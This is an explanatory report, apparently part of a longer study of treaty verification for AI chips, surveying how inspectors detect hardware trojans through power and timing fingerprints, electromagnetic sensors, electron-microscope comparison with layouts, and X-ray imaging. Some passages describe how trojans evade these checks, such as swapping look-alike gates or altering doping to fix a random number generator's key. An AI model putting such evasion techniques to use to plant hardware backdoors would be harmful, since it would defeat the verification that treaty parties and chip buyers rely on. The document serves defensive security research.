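Inspectors can still make an attacker's job harder by choosing their inputs after the chips leave the factory and mixing random tests with several targeted methods. They can also measure the chip's power use while the tests run. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra note in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis* that checking outputs may miss a trojan that is only partly activated. If a test sets seven of a trigger's eight signals to their rare values, the chip's answer is still correct, but some of the added gates may switch and draw a little extra power.

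## IBM's power fingerprints and the lack of a trusted reference chip

To find a trojan by the extra power it draws, an inspector has to know how much the chip would draw without it. That is hard to establish because no two chips from the same factory draw exactly the same amount.

### The 2007 experiment

*Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007), a paper from IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, proposes a way to check a batch of chips for trojans. An inspector takes a few chips from the batch, runs a fixed set of tests and records their power use, temperature or radio emissions. The inspector then takes those chips apart and compares each layer with the original masks. If the chips are clean, their recordings become the fingerprint of the batch. The inspector runs the same tests on the remaining chips and rejects any that don't fit the fingerprint.

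This would suit a treaty because inspectors could destroy ten chips and screen thousands of others without harming them. Screening could cover every device, unlike Aarne and Petrie's sample of one in a thousand.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, on circuits for AES and RSA encryption. They added trojans triggered by a timer or a particular value. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives the trojans' sizes as 0.01 to 10 percent of the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) describes only the RSA circuits and puts the largest trojan at 1.4 percent. The simulated manufacturing variation was ±2, ±5 or ±7.5 percent.

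The team reported detecting trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit, but the result depends heavily on the variation. Jin and Makris consider the method useful when the trojan is fairly large and the variation fairly low, and warn that small trojans could escape detection at 7.5 percent variation.

Comparing total power was not enough, so the team used a statistical technique that separates the normal differences between clean chips from other differences. Suppose clean chips draw between 95 and 105 milliwatts in one test and always twice as much in a second test. A chip that draws 100 milliwatts in the first and 203 in the second is within the normal range both times, but the ratio is wrong. The technique checks for this kind of mismatch across a long series of readings. On real chips the ratio varies a little because individual transistors differ at random, and a trojan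 can hide within that smaller variation.

Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to change how they design chips. Nvidia's Blackwell has about 208 billion transistors.

### Why a small trojan disappears in a large chip

Suppose each gate uses one unit of power, and manufacturing variation can raise or lower a chip's total power use by up to 5 percent. An attacker adds the same 100-gate trojan to a small chip and a large one, and all of the trojan's gates are switching.

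| | Small chip | Large chip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal power of a clean chip | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest normal deviation | 50 | 50,000 |
| Power added by the trojan | 100 | 100 |
| Trojan's power divided by the deviation | 2 | 0.002 |

A clean small chip never draws more than 1,050 units, so a typical infected one, at 1,100, stands out. Clean large chips draw anywhere from 950,000 to 1,050,000 units, so the extra 100 from a trojan would go unnoticed.

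Averaging repeated measurements removes noise from the instrument but not differences between chips, because a chip whose transistors leak more current than usual will leak just as much each time. A 5 percent difference between two of the A2 team's processors would be at least 600 times as large as the power that the A2 trigger used in simulation. For an AI chip that draws 1,000 watts, 5 percent is 50 watts, enough to run more than 2,000 of those processors.

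Inspectors are more likely to detect a trojan if they keep most of the chip idle and measure the current in several places. UNM's slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues (2010) on 45 real chips from a 65-nanometre IBM process. Each chip contained circuits that could imitate a trojan drawing 8 to 62 microamps, and the team measured the current at four power connections. A trojan close to one connection raises that connection's share of the current. Comparing the connections in pairs exposed some of the imitation trojans, and correcting for differences in each chip's power wiring exposed more. The trojan-free readings used for comparison came from the same chips with the imitation trojans switched off, but an inspector can't switch off a real trojan.

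### Timing, radio emissions and impedance

Chip size matters less for timing. A signal might pass through 20 gates between one register and the next. A trojan that adds another gate to that path delays the signal by about 5 percent, whether the chip has a thousand gates or a billion.

Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean and 800 infected copies of an encryption circuit with about 3,100 gates, with delays that varied by up to 7.5 percent. They recorded 10,432 delays for each copy. The method caught every copy in which the trojan altered a signal, although these trojans had only about four gates. It did less well with a 24-gate counter that read a signal without altering it, which is all a trojan has to do to a signing key in order to leak it. They concluded that the method needed more work for trojans of this kind.

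Some delays are also too small for the instruments to detect. UNM's slides describe an on-chip timer with a resolution of about 25 trillionths of a second, but the A2 trigger slowed its wire by only 1.2 trillionths.

Engineers can also build many small timing sensors, such as ring oscillators, into a chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches continuously, at a speed that depends on the transistors and the local supply voltage. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that a network of ring oscillators on a 28-nanometre process correctly classified every device as clean or infected, though the test used only one benchmark trojan.

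An inspector can use radio emissions to focus on one part of the chip. In *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2024) designed an encryption chip with a grid of wires in its top two metal layers and had it made in TSMC's 65-nanometre process. Switches connect the wires into coils of different sizes and positions, so the grid can pick up the magnetic field from a chosen area. The grid's signal was about 110 times as strong as the noise, compared with about five times for the external probe they used and an estimated 50 times for the best one on the market.

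The chip contained four trojans, and the sensors detected and located all of them within 10 milliseconds. However, even the smallest had 329 cells, or 1.14 percent of the chip, whereas A2's trigger can be a single gate. The method also relies on comparing the same chip with the trojan inactive and active. Two of the four trojans were of a type that is always on, so the team added a switch to turn them on and off for the experiment. An always-on trojan in a delivered chip would have no inactive period to compare with.

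A suspect foundry would also make the sensors. Wang and colleagues point out that the top metal layers are thick and fairly easy to inspect, and that a second foundry could add them. A Prover might also use the grid to read the signing key. The team answers that an attacker with physical access may be able to read the key anyway. This offers little reassurance, because the Prover runs the building and has that access.

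A dormant trojan is harder to detect through power or radio emissions because it hardly switches. But it still changes the chip's impedance, which is how strongly the power wiring resists signals at different frequencies. An inspector sends a weak signal into the wiring and measures how much reflects back. The trojan's extra transistors and wires alter the reflection slightly. Ordinary differences between genuine chips do too, and *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) calls these differences one of the main challenges.

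*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes how a circuit on one chiplet, a piece of silicon packaged with others, can sense changes in a neighbouring chiplet. Using 500 measurements of each, the method distinguished an encryption circuit with a key-leaking trojan from a clean one. A Verifier that supplied one chiplet in a large AI chip might be able to check the neighbouring chiplets this way, but it would first need measurements of clean ones, as in the experiment.

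### Replacing the clean chip

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) observes that most methods that use radio emissions still need either a golden reference, meaning a chip known to be clean, or a set of examples already labelled clean or infected. Inspectors can get a reference by destructively inspecting chips, but confirming that every layer of a modern chip is clean is a major project, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

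A simulation based on a trusted design can substitute for a trusted chip. UNM's slides describe a method by Ismari and colleagues (2016) that simulates each path's delay once and compares it with the average over many real chips. Averaging cancels out most of the random variation between chips. If a delay varies by 50 trillionths of a second from chip to chip, the average over 100 chips will typically be within 5 trillionths of the true value. A trojan that adds 25 trillionths to the delay in every chip still shifts the average by the full 25, so the method is unusually good at finding a trojan that a foundry has put into all the chips.

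Averaging also doesn't remove errors in the simulation. If the simulation is wrong by 30 trillionths of a second, clean chips will look infected. The foundry normally supplies the data on how its transistors behave, so a dishonest one could overstate their delay or power use to hide what a trojan adds.

Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, tested simulated references on circuit boards, which are much simpler than chips. They simulated how a board's power wiring would reflect signals, then added capacitors to a real board to imitate tampering. For each simulation, the board with the matching number of capacitors always fitted best. But a board with seven capacitors differed from the seven-capacitor simulation by a score of 170, and from the five-capacitor simulation by only 60. An inspector who used one threshold for both designs could therefore reject a genuine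 seven-capacitor board and accept a five-capacitor board to which two had been added. The method also works only if the inspector roughly knows the electrical properties of the components.

An inspector can also compare different parts of the same chip. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, activate one region at a time and calculate the relative difference in current between each pair:

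S = (I<sub>1</sub> − I<sub>2</sub>) / I<sub>1</sub>

Suppose a clean chip uses 100 units of current in its adder and 80 in its subtractor, so S is 0.20. Another clean chip that uses 10 percent more current everywhere has currents of 110 and 88, and S is still 0.20. If a trojan adds 4 units to the first chip's subtractor, the subtractor's current of 84 is well within the normal range, but S falls to 0.16.

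In simulations with transistor variations of up to 20 percent, the method detected about 94 percent of infected circuits, although the trojan took up less than 0.01 percent of the area. It also raised false alarms for 0.9 percent of the clean copies of one circuit and 2.3 percent of the other. If those figures held for a batch of 10,000 verification chips, ten of them infected, inspectors would flag about nine infected chips and at least 90 clean ones. They could take apart the flagged chips to find out which were infected, but they couldn't accuse a government of cheating based on an alarm alone.

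Du and colleagues also tried the method on ten reconfigurable chips and identified both of the infected ones. They set the limits using the eight clean chips and reused two of those in the final test, so this experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The method also still needs clean chips, or a good simulation, to establish how the regions should compare.

Comparing identical regions within a chip reduces the need for a trusted reference chip. All the computing units on a Blackwell chip should use about the same current for the same task, so a trojan in one of them might stand out. A foundry could avoid this by putting the trojan in every unit, or in a part that has no duplicate, such as a guarantee processor's signing circuit.

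*Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2017) instead compares a chip with itself at two times. The method returns the chip to the same starting state and repeats the same instructions. A clean circuit should draw the same current both times, apart from measurement noise. If a trojan contains a counter, the counter will have advanced, so its gates will switch differently. Manufacturing variation no longer matters, and the method works even if every chip has the trojan.

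But a trojan that only compares wires with a fixed pattern has no memory and behaves the same way both times. The tests also have to advance the trojan's counter, which is difficult if the counter responds only to very rare events. Inspectors also need to know the design well enough to reset the whole legitimate circuit, including any clocks and random number generators. Hoque and colleagues assume the original hardware description code contains nothing malicious.

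A Verifier could also buy the same AI chip anonymously in several countries and compare those chips with the ones in the Prover's data centre. This could expose a substitution aimed at one customer, such as the NSA's altered shipments, as long as some other customers received clean chips. For a verification chip, the parties could have two foundries make the same design and compare the results. They would have to trust that the foundries were not working together. Chips from different factories also differ in speed and power even when their circuits are the same, so the comparison would reveal only fairly large trojans.

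Outlier detection assumes that most chips are clean. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how inspectors already use it to find counterfeits, by measuring many parts and flagging those outside the expected range. If 20 chips in a batch of 1,000 have a trojan large enough to measure, they may form a separate group. If 500 have it, the inspectors will see two groups and can take apart a chip from each to find out which is clean. If all 1,000 have it, the chips form a single group and the inspectors have no outliers to flag.

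Some recent methods try to judge a chip without comparing it to another, by looking for patterns that clean circuits supposedly don't produce. In *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) recorded radio emissions from an encryption circuit on a reconfigurable chip. They divided the recordings into short and long time windows, measured how steady each frequency was from run to run, and counted how many statistical clusters, up to ten, they needed to describe the pattern. For the clean circuit, the number of clusters varied. With an always-on trojan that leaked the key, it stayed near ten for every window length. With a ring oscillator of 101 gates, the number was high for short windows and fell as the windows got longer.

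The experiment compared one clean circuit with two trojans, so it can't show how many other clean circuits would look suspicious. A clean verification chip might, because it needs random numbers and many random number generators contain ring oscillators. An inspector who uses the method has to rely on general assumptions about how clean circuits behave, and may need a fair number of clean chips to test them.

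### When every chip has the same backdoor

If the vendor of a guarantee processor includes a 100-gate backdoor in the design, every chip has the extra gates. Their power use becomes part of the fingerprint, so a chip without the backdoor would look unusual.

A backdoor in the vendor's design would also appear in chips from a second foundry and in a simulation based on that design. So would a backdoor in a bought-in circuit block, a case that Jain and colleagues leave outside the scope of their survey.

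Comparing a chip with itself is less prone to this blind spot. The sensor grid could still detect a hidden circuit that suddenly became active. But someone would have to decide whether that activity was legitimate, and a dishonest designer could describe it in the manual as a self-test. In the comparison over time, an inspector who followed the vendor's instructions for resetting the chip might also reset the backdoor.

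If the designer is a suspect, the Verifier has to examine the design before measuring any chips, because measurements alone would show only that the chips are alike. Once its experts have accepted the design and confirmed that a few finished chips match it, fingerprinting can help them check the rest of the batch.

Fingerprints could also help after the chips have passed inspection. The parties could record each chip's impedance and timing before it left the inspection site and measure them again in the data centre. Comparing a chip with its own earlier record removes most of the effect of manufacturing variation, though temperature and age still affect the readings. The variation that hides a small trojan would also make it harder for a Prover to swap the chip unnoticed.

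The Prover would also object to these measurements, because spies use the same kinds of instrument to extract secrets from chips. The parties could take the first recording before the chip generates its signing key. For later recordings, they could disconnect the chip from the Prover's models and data and run only agreed tests that never use the key.

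## The Bochum experiment and electron microscope comparison of chips with their layouts

To fingerprint a batch of chips, inspectors need a few chips that they already know are clean. To establish that those chips are clean, they have to open them, photograph the circuits and compare the pictures with the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. They need an electron microscope, which scans a surface with a narrow beam of electrons and shows details too small to see with visible light. X-ray imaging is the main alternative. According to Baker and colleagues, the chip industry already photographs chips layer by layer to investigate failures and to gather evidence for lawsuits over copied designs.

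Almost no one had published a complete test of the method on real chips before Puschner, Moos and colleagues did so in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Most of the team worked in Bochum, Germany, at Ruhr University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The country's Federal Criminal Police Office also took part.

### Altering the drawings instead of the chips

Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so a "red team" altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The chips then differed from the altered layouts just as a chip with a trojan would differ from its original layout. A "blue team" received the chips and the altered files and had to find the differences without knowing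 where they were.

The red team made ten changes at random positions in each layout. At four of these positions, the chip had a working gate where the altered layout showed only a filler cell. At the other six, the chip had a different gate of the same size. One slide from the team's talk reverses these two numbers, but the description of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, confirms them. The four chips had 3.4 million cells in total, so the blue team was looking for 40 cells, or about one in 85,000.

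A chip's gates are underneath all its wiring, so the blue team worked from the back. They ground the chip down with a milling machine, dissolved the remaining silicon behind the gates with choline hydroxide, and took several thousand overlapping pictures. Software stitched these into one image, which was mirrored because the pictures were taken from behind, and was also slightly distorted. After correcting both problems, the software placed the layout over the image and cut out a picture of every cell.

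The most useful features in these pictures are the vias, small metal plugs that connect a gate to the wires above it. They show up as bright dots. Filler cells have no dots, so dots where the layout shows filler mean that someone has added a gate. To find replaced gates, the software compared each cell with another on the same chip that had the same label in the layout. If the pictures differed, it flagged the cell for a person to check.

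| Process | Cells | Area imaged (mm²) | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False alarms | Hours of imaging | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 | 2 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 | 5 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 | 4 |

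The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added gate. This suggests that the method would also catch trojans like A2, which need at least one extra gate.

All three misses were replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. A person could check those 360 in six hours at a minute each, so they were a minor nuisance at this scale. Debris and dust caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner's team expects better results from a clean room and microscopes built for photographing chips. Inspectors could also photograph a second chip, since dust is unlikely to land in the same place on both.

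The software needs little information about the design. The published layout files contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label that shows which cells are of the same type. A company could give inspectors a file like this without disclosing what any cell does or how the cells are connected. But the software then has to take its reference pictures from the suspect chip. If a type of cell appears only once, the software has nothing to compare it with, and an inspector would need the detailed drawing of that cell.

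The Bochum images also don't show most of the wiring. If a foundry left every gate alone but rerouted a wire in a higher layer, the chip would pass this inspection. To check the wires, inspectors have to remove the chip's layers one at a time (delayering) and photograph each one.

### How long a large chip would take

Imaging the 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that speed, one microscope running day and night would need about three days for a device of 2 square millimetres and more than three years for an AI chip of 800 square millimetres.

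Imaging speed depends on the microscope's settings as well as the chip, since the 40-nanometre chip took 50 hours per square millimetre and the 65-nanometre chip only 12. AI chips have much finer features than the four chips in the experiment, and finer features need smaller pixels. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels, which would increase the imaging time from three years to nearly 14.

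The number of false alarms would also grow with the area. At the 28-nanometre chip's rate, an 800-square-millimetre chip would produce about 300,000 false alarms. One person checking one alarm a minute would need about two and a half years of full-time work to get through them.

These figures cover only the layer that contains the gates. Baker and colleagues cite a count of up to 100 layers for modern chips. At the same speed, one microscope would take about 340 years to photograph 100 layers of the large chip and about ten months for the small device. The real times would be shorter because the wires in the upper layers are much thicker and need fewer pixels.

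Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to share out the work:

- Inspectors can take one copy of the chip for each layer, strip each copy down to a different layer and photograph them all at the same time.
- They can photograph the same layer of several chips at once. They need more than one picture of each layer anyway, to remove noise.
- They can divide up a single layer, either by using a microscope with many electron beams or by cutting the chip into slices.

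Machines that write chip masks already use up to 260,000 beams, though they draw patterns rather than photograph them. A microscope with 100 beams, each as fast as the one in Bochum, would photograph the gates of the large chip in under two weeks. All three methods cost more money, and the first two also destroy more chips.

Another drawback of using a different copy of the chip for each layer is that it assumes all the copies are the same. If only one chip in a hundred has a trojan, nearly all the pictures will come from clean chips. The method suits a search for a trojan present in every chip. To look for a rare one, inspectors have to examine the same revealing layer, such as the one with the gates, in every chip they sample.

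Inspectors can also save time by photographing only part of each chip. Baker and colleagues suggest concentrating on a known security module, which on an AI chip might reduce the area to photograph from 800 square millimetres to a few. A trojan elsewhere would still need a wire into the module to steal the signing key directly, and delayering could reveal that wire. However, inspecting only the module would miss a trojan that corrupted the measurements before they reached it.

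### How many chips to destroy

This process destroys the chip, because inspectors dissolve the silicon behind the gates or strip off the wires. They therefore cannot use it on the chip that will sign the reports. They have to destroy a random sample of chips and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose a share p of the chips contains a trojan and the inspectors take n of them at random from a large stock. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

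1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip, inspectors need to sample 29 chips if 10 percent are altered, and 299 if 1 percent are altered. When the altered share is small, the required sample is roughly three divided by that share. The size of the batch hardly matters, so if 1 percent are altered, 299 chips are enough for a batch of 100,000 or a million.

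That calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. The blue team found only half of the replaced gates at 28 nanometres. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of spotting the trojan in each altered chip, they would need to examine 598 chips instead of 299.

At $30,000 each, 299 AI chips cost about $9 million, which is minor compared with $3 billion for a batch of 100,000. The main obstacle is microscope time. Photographing only the gates of 299 large chips would take about 1,000 years on one microscope. For 299 devices of 2 square millimetres each, it would take two and a half years, or a month with 30 microscopes.

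The number of chips an attacker can alter depends partly on how the foundry prints them. A mask covers a little over 800 square millimetres, so it has room for only one copy of the design of a very large AI chip. If the trojan is in the mask, every chip has it and inspectors can find it by examining a single chip. To alter only some of the chips, the foundry would have to make a second set of masks, which more of its staff would probably notice.

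Small devices make it easier for an attacker to evade random sampling. A single exposure has room for about 400 copies of a 2-square-millimetre device, and a dishonest foundry could alter just one of them on the mask. Only 0.25 percent of the devices would then have the trojan, so a random sample would need almost 1,200 devices for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. Inspectors who were present when workers cut up the wafer could instead take all 400 devices from one exposure, which would cover every position on the mask. The total area of those devices would be no larger than that of one AI chip.

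Choosing the sample after installation guards against substitution in transit, but a chip that has been in service contains a signing key that an inspector with a microscope might be able to read. The parties would have to revoke each sampled chip's key before anyone opened the chip. They would also have to sample again whenever new chips arrived, because a foundry can change its masks between batches.

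### Gates that look the same

The three misses at 28 nanometres could have happened because the images were too poor or because the gates really did look alike. The red team had also chosen its replacements at random, whereas a real attacker would choose gates that are hard to tell apart. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, published in March 2026, used the Bochum images to investigate both points.

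For each type of gate, the researchers took 50 examples where possible, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the noise and left a pattern of dots. They then compared every pair of gates with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of dots that match, so two gates with 16 distinct dots between them, 12 of which match, score 0.75.

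Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes, but 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs of 28-nanometre gates had identical patterns, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The most similar pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Sharper pictures would not distinguish the identical pairs, because their dots are in the same places.

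Nearly all the look-alikes are pairs of gates that give opposite outputs for the same inputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. A buffer repeats its input, and an inverter reverses it. The paper calls these pairs invisible inversions.

The researchers also built a new detector, which flags a gate if its dots fit another type clearly better than the type named in the layout. It found all 24 of the replaced gates in the Bochum chips, including the three that the blue team had missed, so the original software caused those misses, not the microscope. The new detector also cut the false alarms for replaced gates at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. But on the 65-nanometre chip it raised more than 5,000, compared with six for the original method, because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers recommend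 using both methods together.

The detector did well in this test because none of the random replacements had swapped a gate for one that looks the same. When the researchers simulated such swaps, the detector missed most of them. They doubt that a skilled person would do better, and nobody could check millions of gates by eye anyway.

To find out what an attacker could do with so few gates, the researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor. Ibex prevents ordinary programs from reading protected memory. In the 65-nanometre version, swapping three XNOR gates for XOR gates made the processor grant every request. In the 28-nanometre version, two swaps between inverters and buffers were enough. The wiring stayed the same, so the altered layouts would look the same as the originals in images such as those from Bochum. The team did not manufacture either version.

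This backdoor has no trigger, so any test program that tried to read protected memory would expose it. The researchers acknowledge that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. Each swap has to use gates that are already in the right places and have a twin, so a complicated trojan is difficult to build. Combining the microscope with ordinary testing would therefore leave an attacker far fewer options than either method alone.

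A designer can also avoid the problem by leaving out the gates that look identical. When the researchers told the design software not to use the nine types of gate that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres, the processor became 0.013 percent larger and used 0.022 percent more power. A foundry could still insert one of the banned gates, but it would no longer match anything in the layout, so the swap would be visible under the microscope. Anyone designing a verification chip should do this, since it adds very little area or power use and each library of gates has to be analysed only once.

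The researchers expect look-alikes to become more common as features shrink, but they examined only four libraries, the newest for a 28-nanometre process. They also assume that the attacker can only use gates from the foundry's existing library. A foundry working for a government could draw a new gate whose dots matched those of a legitimate one, and banning gates from the library would not prevent that.

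### Changes below the wiring

A foundry can also change what a gate does without altering its shape. Transistors work because the foundry adds traces of other elements to the silicon, a process called doping. One kind of doping gives the silicon extra electrons and another gives it a shortage of them. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that using the wrong kind in parts of a gate can make it always output 1. The metal layers, the transistor outlines and everything else that inspectors normally photograph stay the same.

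Their main example was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage encrypts a counter with a secret key, and both the 128-bit counter and the 128-bit key come from physical randomness. The trojan fixes the whole key and most of the counter at values the attacker knows. If 32 bits of the counter still vary, the output passes NIST's statistical tests for randomness. But an attacker could try every possibility in under a minute, so a verification chip that took its signing nonces from this generator would expose its private key.

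The generator has a built-in self-test that should have caught this. It feeds in fixed values and checks a short checksum of the output. The altered generator's output was wrong, but Becker and colleagues could still make its checksum match the expected value.

An ordinary scan test would have been more effective, because a register that always outputs the same value is a stuck-at fault. The Intel design relied on the self-test alone for security reasons, presumably because a scan chain would let an attacker read the random numbers. A verification chip could include the generator in the scan chain if its designers disabled the chain after inspection.

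Scan tests would not catch the team's other example, which altered two gates in an encryption circuit built to resist attacks that measure its power use. The gates always gave the right outputs, but for two of the eight possible input combinations, an altered gate used almost 80 percent more energy than normal. Someone who knew about this could recover the encryption key by measuring the circuit's power use, while many standard attacks on the circuit still failed.

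Becker and colleagues thought microscope inspection would miss such trojans. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reported that an electron microscope can reveal differences in doping. As the beam scans the chip, it leaves electric charge on the metal contacts. Whether the charge can drain away depends on the doping underneath, so some contacts look brighter than others. Engineers already use this effect to find faults in chips. Sugawara and colleagues demonstrated the technique on a chip made for the purpose, in which differences in doping hid the circuit's function from anyone trying to copy it.

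The reply shows that doping trojans are visible, but not that anyone can search a whole chip for them. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), an extended version of the original paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that special equipment might detect the doping, but they considered this impractical for a design with millions of small transistors. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* likewise predicts that taking uniform pictures of this kind across an entire chip would be extremely expensive.

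The chips must also be prepared differently, because the Bochum team dissolved the silicon from the back, while this method needs the doped silicon in place beneath the contacts. Inspectors would therefore have to set aside some chips for each method. They could limit the search for doping changes to the circuits where a few altered transistors do the most harm, such as the random number generator and the signing circuit. These circuits are small, and a doping trojan has to be inside the circuit it alters, because it adds no wires that could connect it to that circuit from elsewhere on the chip.

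### Whether the layout matches an honest design

In the Bochum experiment, Puschner and colleagues explicitly assumed that the layout was trustworthy, apart from the red team's changes. This assumption is reasonable for a company that designs its own chips, but a Verifier that receives the layout from a rival can't make it, because the designer may have put a backdoor in the layout itself.

The Verifier therefore has to check that the chip matches the hardware description code, which its experts can read and judge. Baker and colleagues call this unsolved problem hardware design attestation. Most buyers never face it because they trust the designer to have checked that the layout matches the code.

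One approach is to work upwards from the silicon. Inspectors first compare the chip with the layout file, extending the Bochum team's comparison to every layer. Software then reads the layout file, identifies the gates, traces the wires between them and produces a netlist, which an equivalence checker compares with the code.

Reading the netlist from a file is much easier than reading it from photographs. In the Bochum experiment, the original software misjudged about one cell in 4,000 at 28 nanometres. An inspector with a layout file can look at each of those cells again. Without the file, every misread gate becomes an error in the reconstructed circuit, and a large chip would have hundreds of thousands of these errors. The equivalence check would fail in many places, and the inspector would have to work out which failures came from misread gates and which from a trojan.

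A netlist also describes only the digital behaviour of a circuit. A dishonest designer could draw an A2 trigger into the layout, and software built to recognise ordinary gates might ignore the capacitor or misclassify it as something harmless. Baker and colleagues therefore say the Verifier must check the layout for analogue additions. In practice, someone would have to confirm that every shape in the layout belongs to a known gate or wire, and examine each type of gate down to its transistors. A library has only hundreds of gate types, so examining them all is manageable.

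The other approach is to work down from the code by running the design software again, provided that the software can be trusted and gives repeatable results. Baker and colleagues quote Amazon's cloud-computing division as saying that designing a single modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, which a government could afford.

Even after a successful match, the Verifier's experts would still have to check the code itself for backdoors and examine how its parts fit together. A vendor could include an open-source security module that outsiders have studied for years, but leave it as a decoy while a different circuit did the signing. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier has to confirm that such a module is connected to the rest of the chip and does its job.

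A full scan could also expose a designer that understates the speed of its AI chips. Inspectors can work out from the layout how many operations the chip performs in each clock cycle, and separately measure the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions. Multiplying the two gives the chip's true maximum speed.

All this would require the designer to reveal far more than the outlines and anonymous labels that were enough in Bochum. Nvidia, for example, would have to show a Chinese Verifier the code for its most valuable product. Baker and colleagues suggest the loss might be smaller than it seems, since spies and hackers have reportedly already stolen large parts of the leading AI chip designs, but that argument is unlikely to persuade a company.

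## X-ray imaging of a chip at 4 nanometres

Inspectors who strip a chip for an electron microscope destroy each layer before they photograph the next, so they can't recheck a doubtful wire. X-rays pass through all the layers, and a computer can turn enough measurements into a three-dimensional image of them. In 2024 a Swiss team imaged part of a modern processor this way, in enough detail to make out individual transistors.

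### An image without a lens

No available X-ray lens can resolve structures a few nanometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The institute, which runs the Swiss Light Source, therefore uses ptychography, in which a computer, instead of a lens, forms the image.

The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense beams of X-rays. Ptychography needs coherent X-rays, whose waves move in step. The wires in a chip scatter these waves, which reinforce each other in some directions and cancel out in others. A detector records the pattern, called a diffraction pattern. Finer details scatter X-rays at wider angles. At a wavelength of 0.21 nanometres, wires 20 nanometres apart deflect the X-rays by about 0.6 degrees, or 7 centimetres on a detector 7 metres away. The beam can therefore be much wider than the details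 it reveals. In the early Swiss experiments it lit a spot 2 micrometres across.

The detector measures how strong the waves are but not whether a crest or a trough is arriving, so many different objects could have produced the same pattern. To narrow down the possibilities, researchers move the sample in small steps so that each spot overlaps its neighbours. The software starts with a guess at the image, calculates the pattern it would produce at one spot, and corrects the guess to fit the measurement. It repeats this at the next spot, which includes part of the same area. After many rounds, the image fits all the patterns.

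That image is flat, so the chip's layers overlap in it. The researchers separate the layers with tomography, rotating the sample to scan it from many angles and combining the scans into a 3D volume, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

### From a pillar to a flat chip

The physicists Anthony Levi and Gabriel Aeppli, who helped start the project, describe in *The Naked Chip* (2022) how the team bought an Intel processor for about $50 and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. The team's image of the cylinder, published in 2017, had a resolution of about 15 nanometres.

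The team needed a cylinder because tomography looks at the sample from every side. As Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020) explain in *LamNI*, a flat chip of thickness t, turned by an angle α, presents the beam with a thickness of

t / cos α

At a tilt of 60 degrees the beam crosses twice the chip's thickness, and at 80 degrees nearly six times. Edge-on, it would cross the full width of the chip, perhaps 10 millimetres, but the Swiss X-rays penetrated only about 30 micrometres.

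Laminography avoids this by keeping the chip tilted as it spins, like a record on a sloping turntable. In the Swiss instrument, the beam meets the axis of rotation at 61 degrees, so it always crosses about twice the chip's thickness. The chip can stay in one piece, but the image is less reliable in depth because the beam never passes through the chip edge-on. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that the depth of some features remained ambiguous even after 2,000 scans.

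The team published its first laminography images in 2019, of a chip from a 16-nanometre process. A coarse scan of an area 0.3 millimetres square, at a resolution of 500 nanometres, took 30 hours. They then scanned a spot 40 micrometres wide at 19 nanometres, which took another 60 hours. They had put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest layer of wiring, and comparing the file with the image made the flaw obvious. The Bochum red team made 40 such changes to design files, and the colleagues checking them didn't know where to look. Levi and Aeppli mention only one flaw and don't describe the comparison as a blind test.

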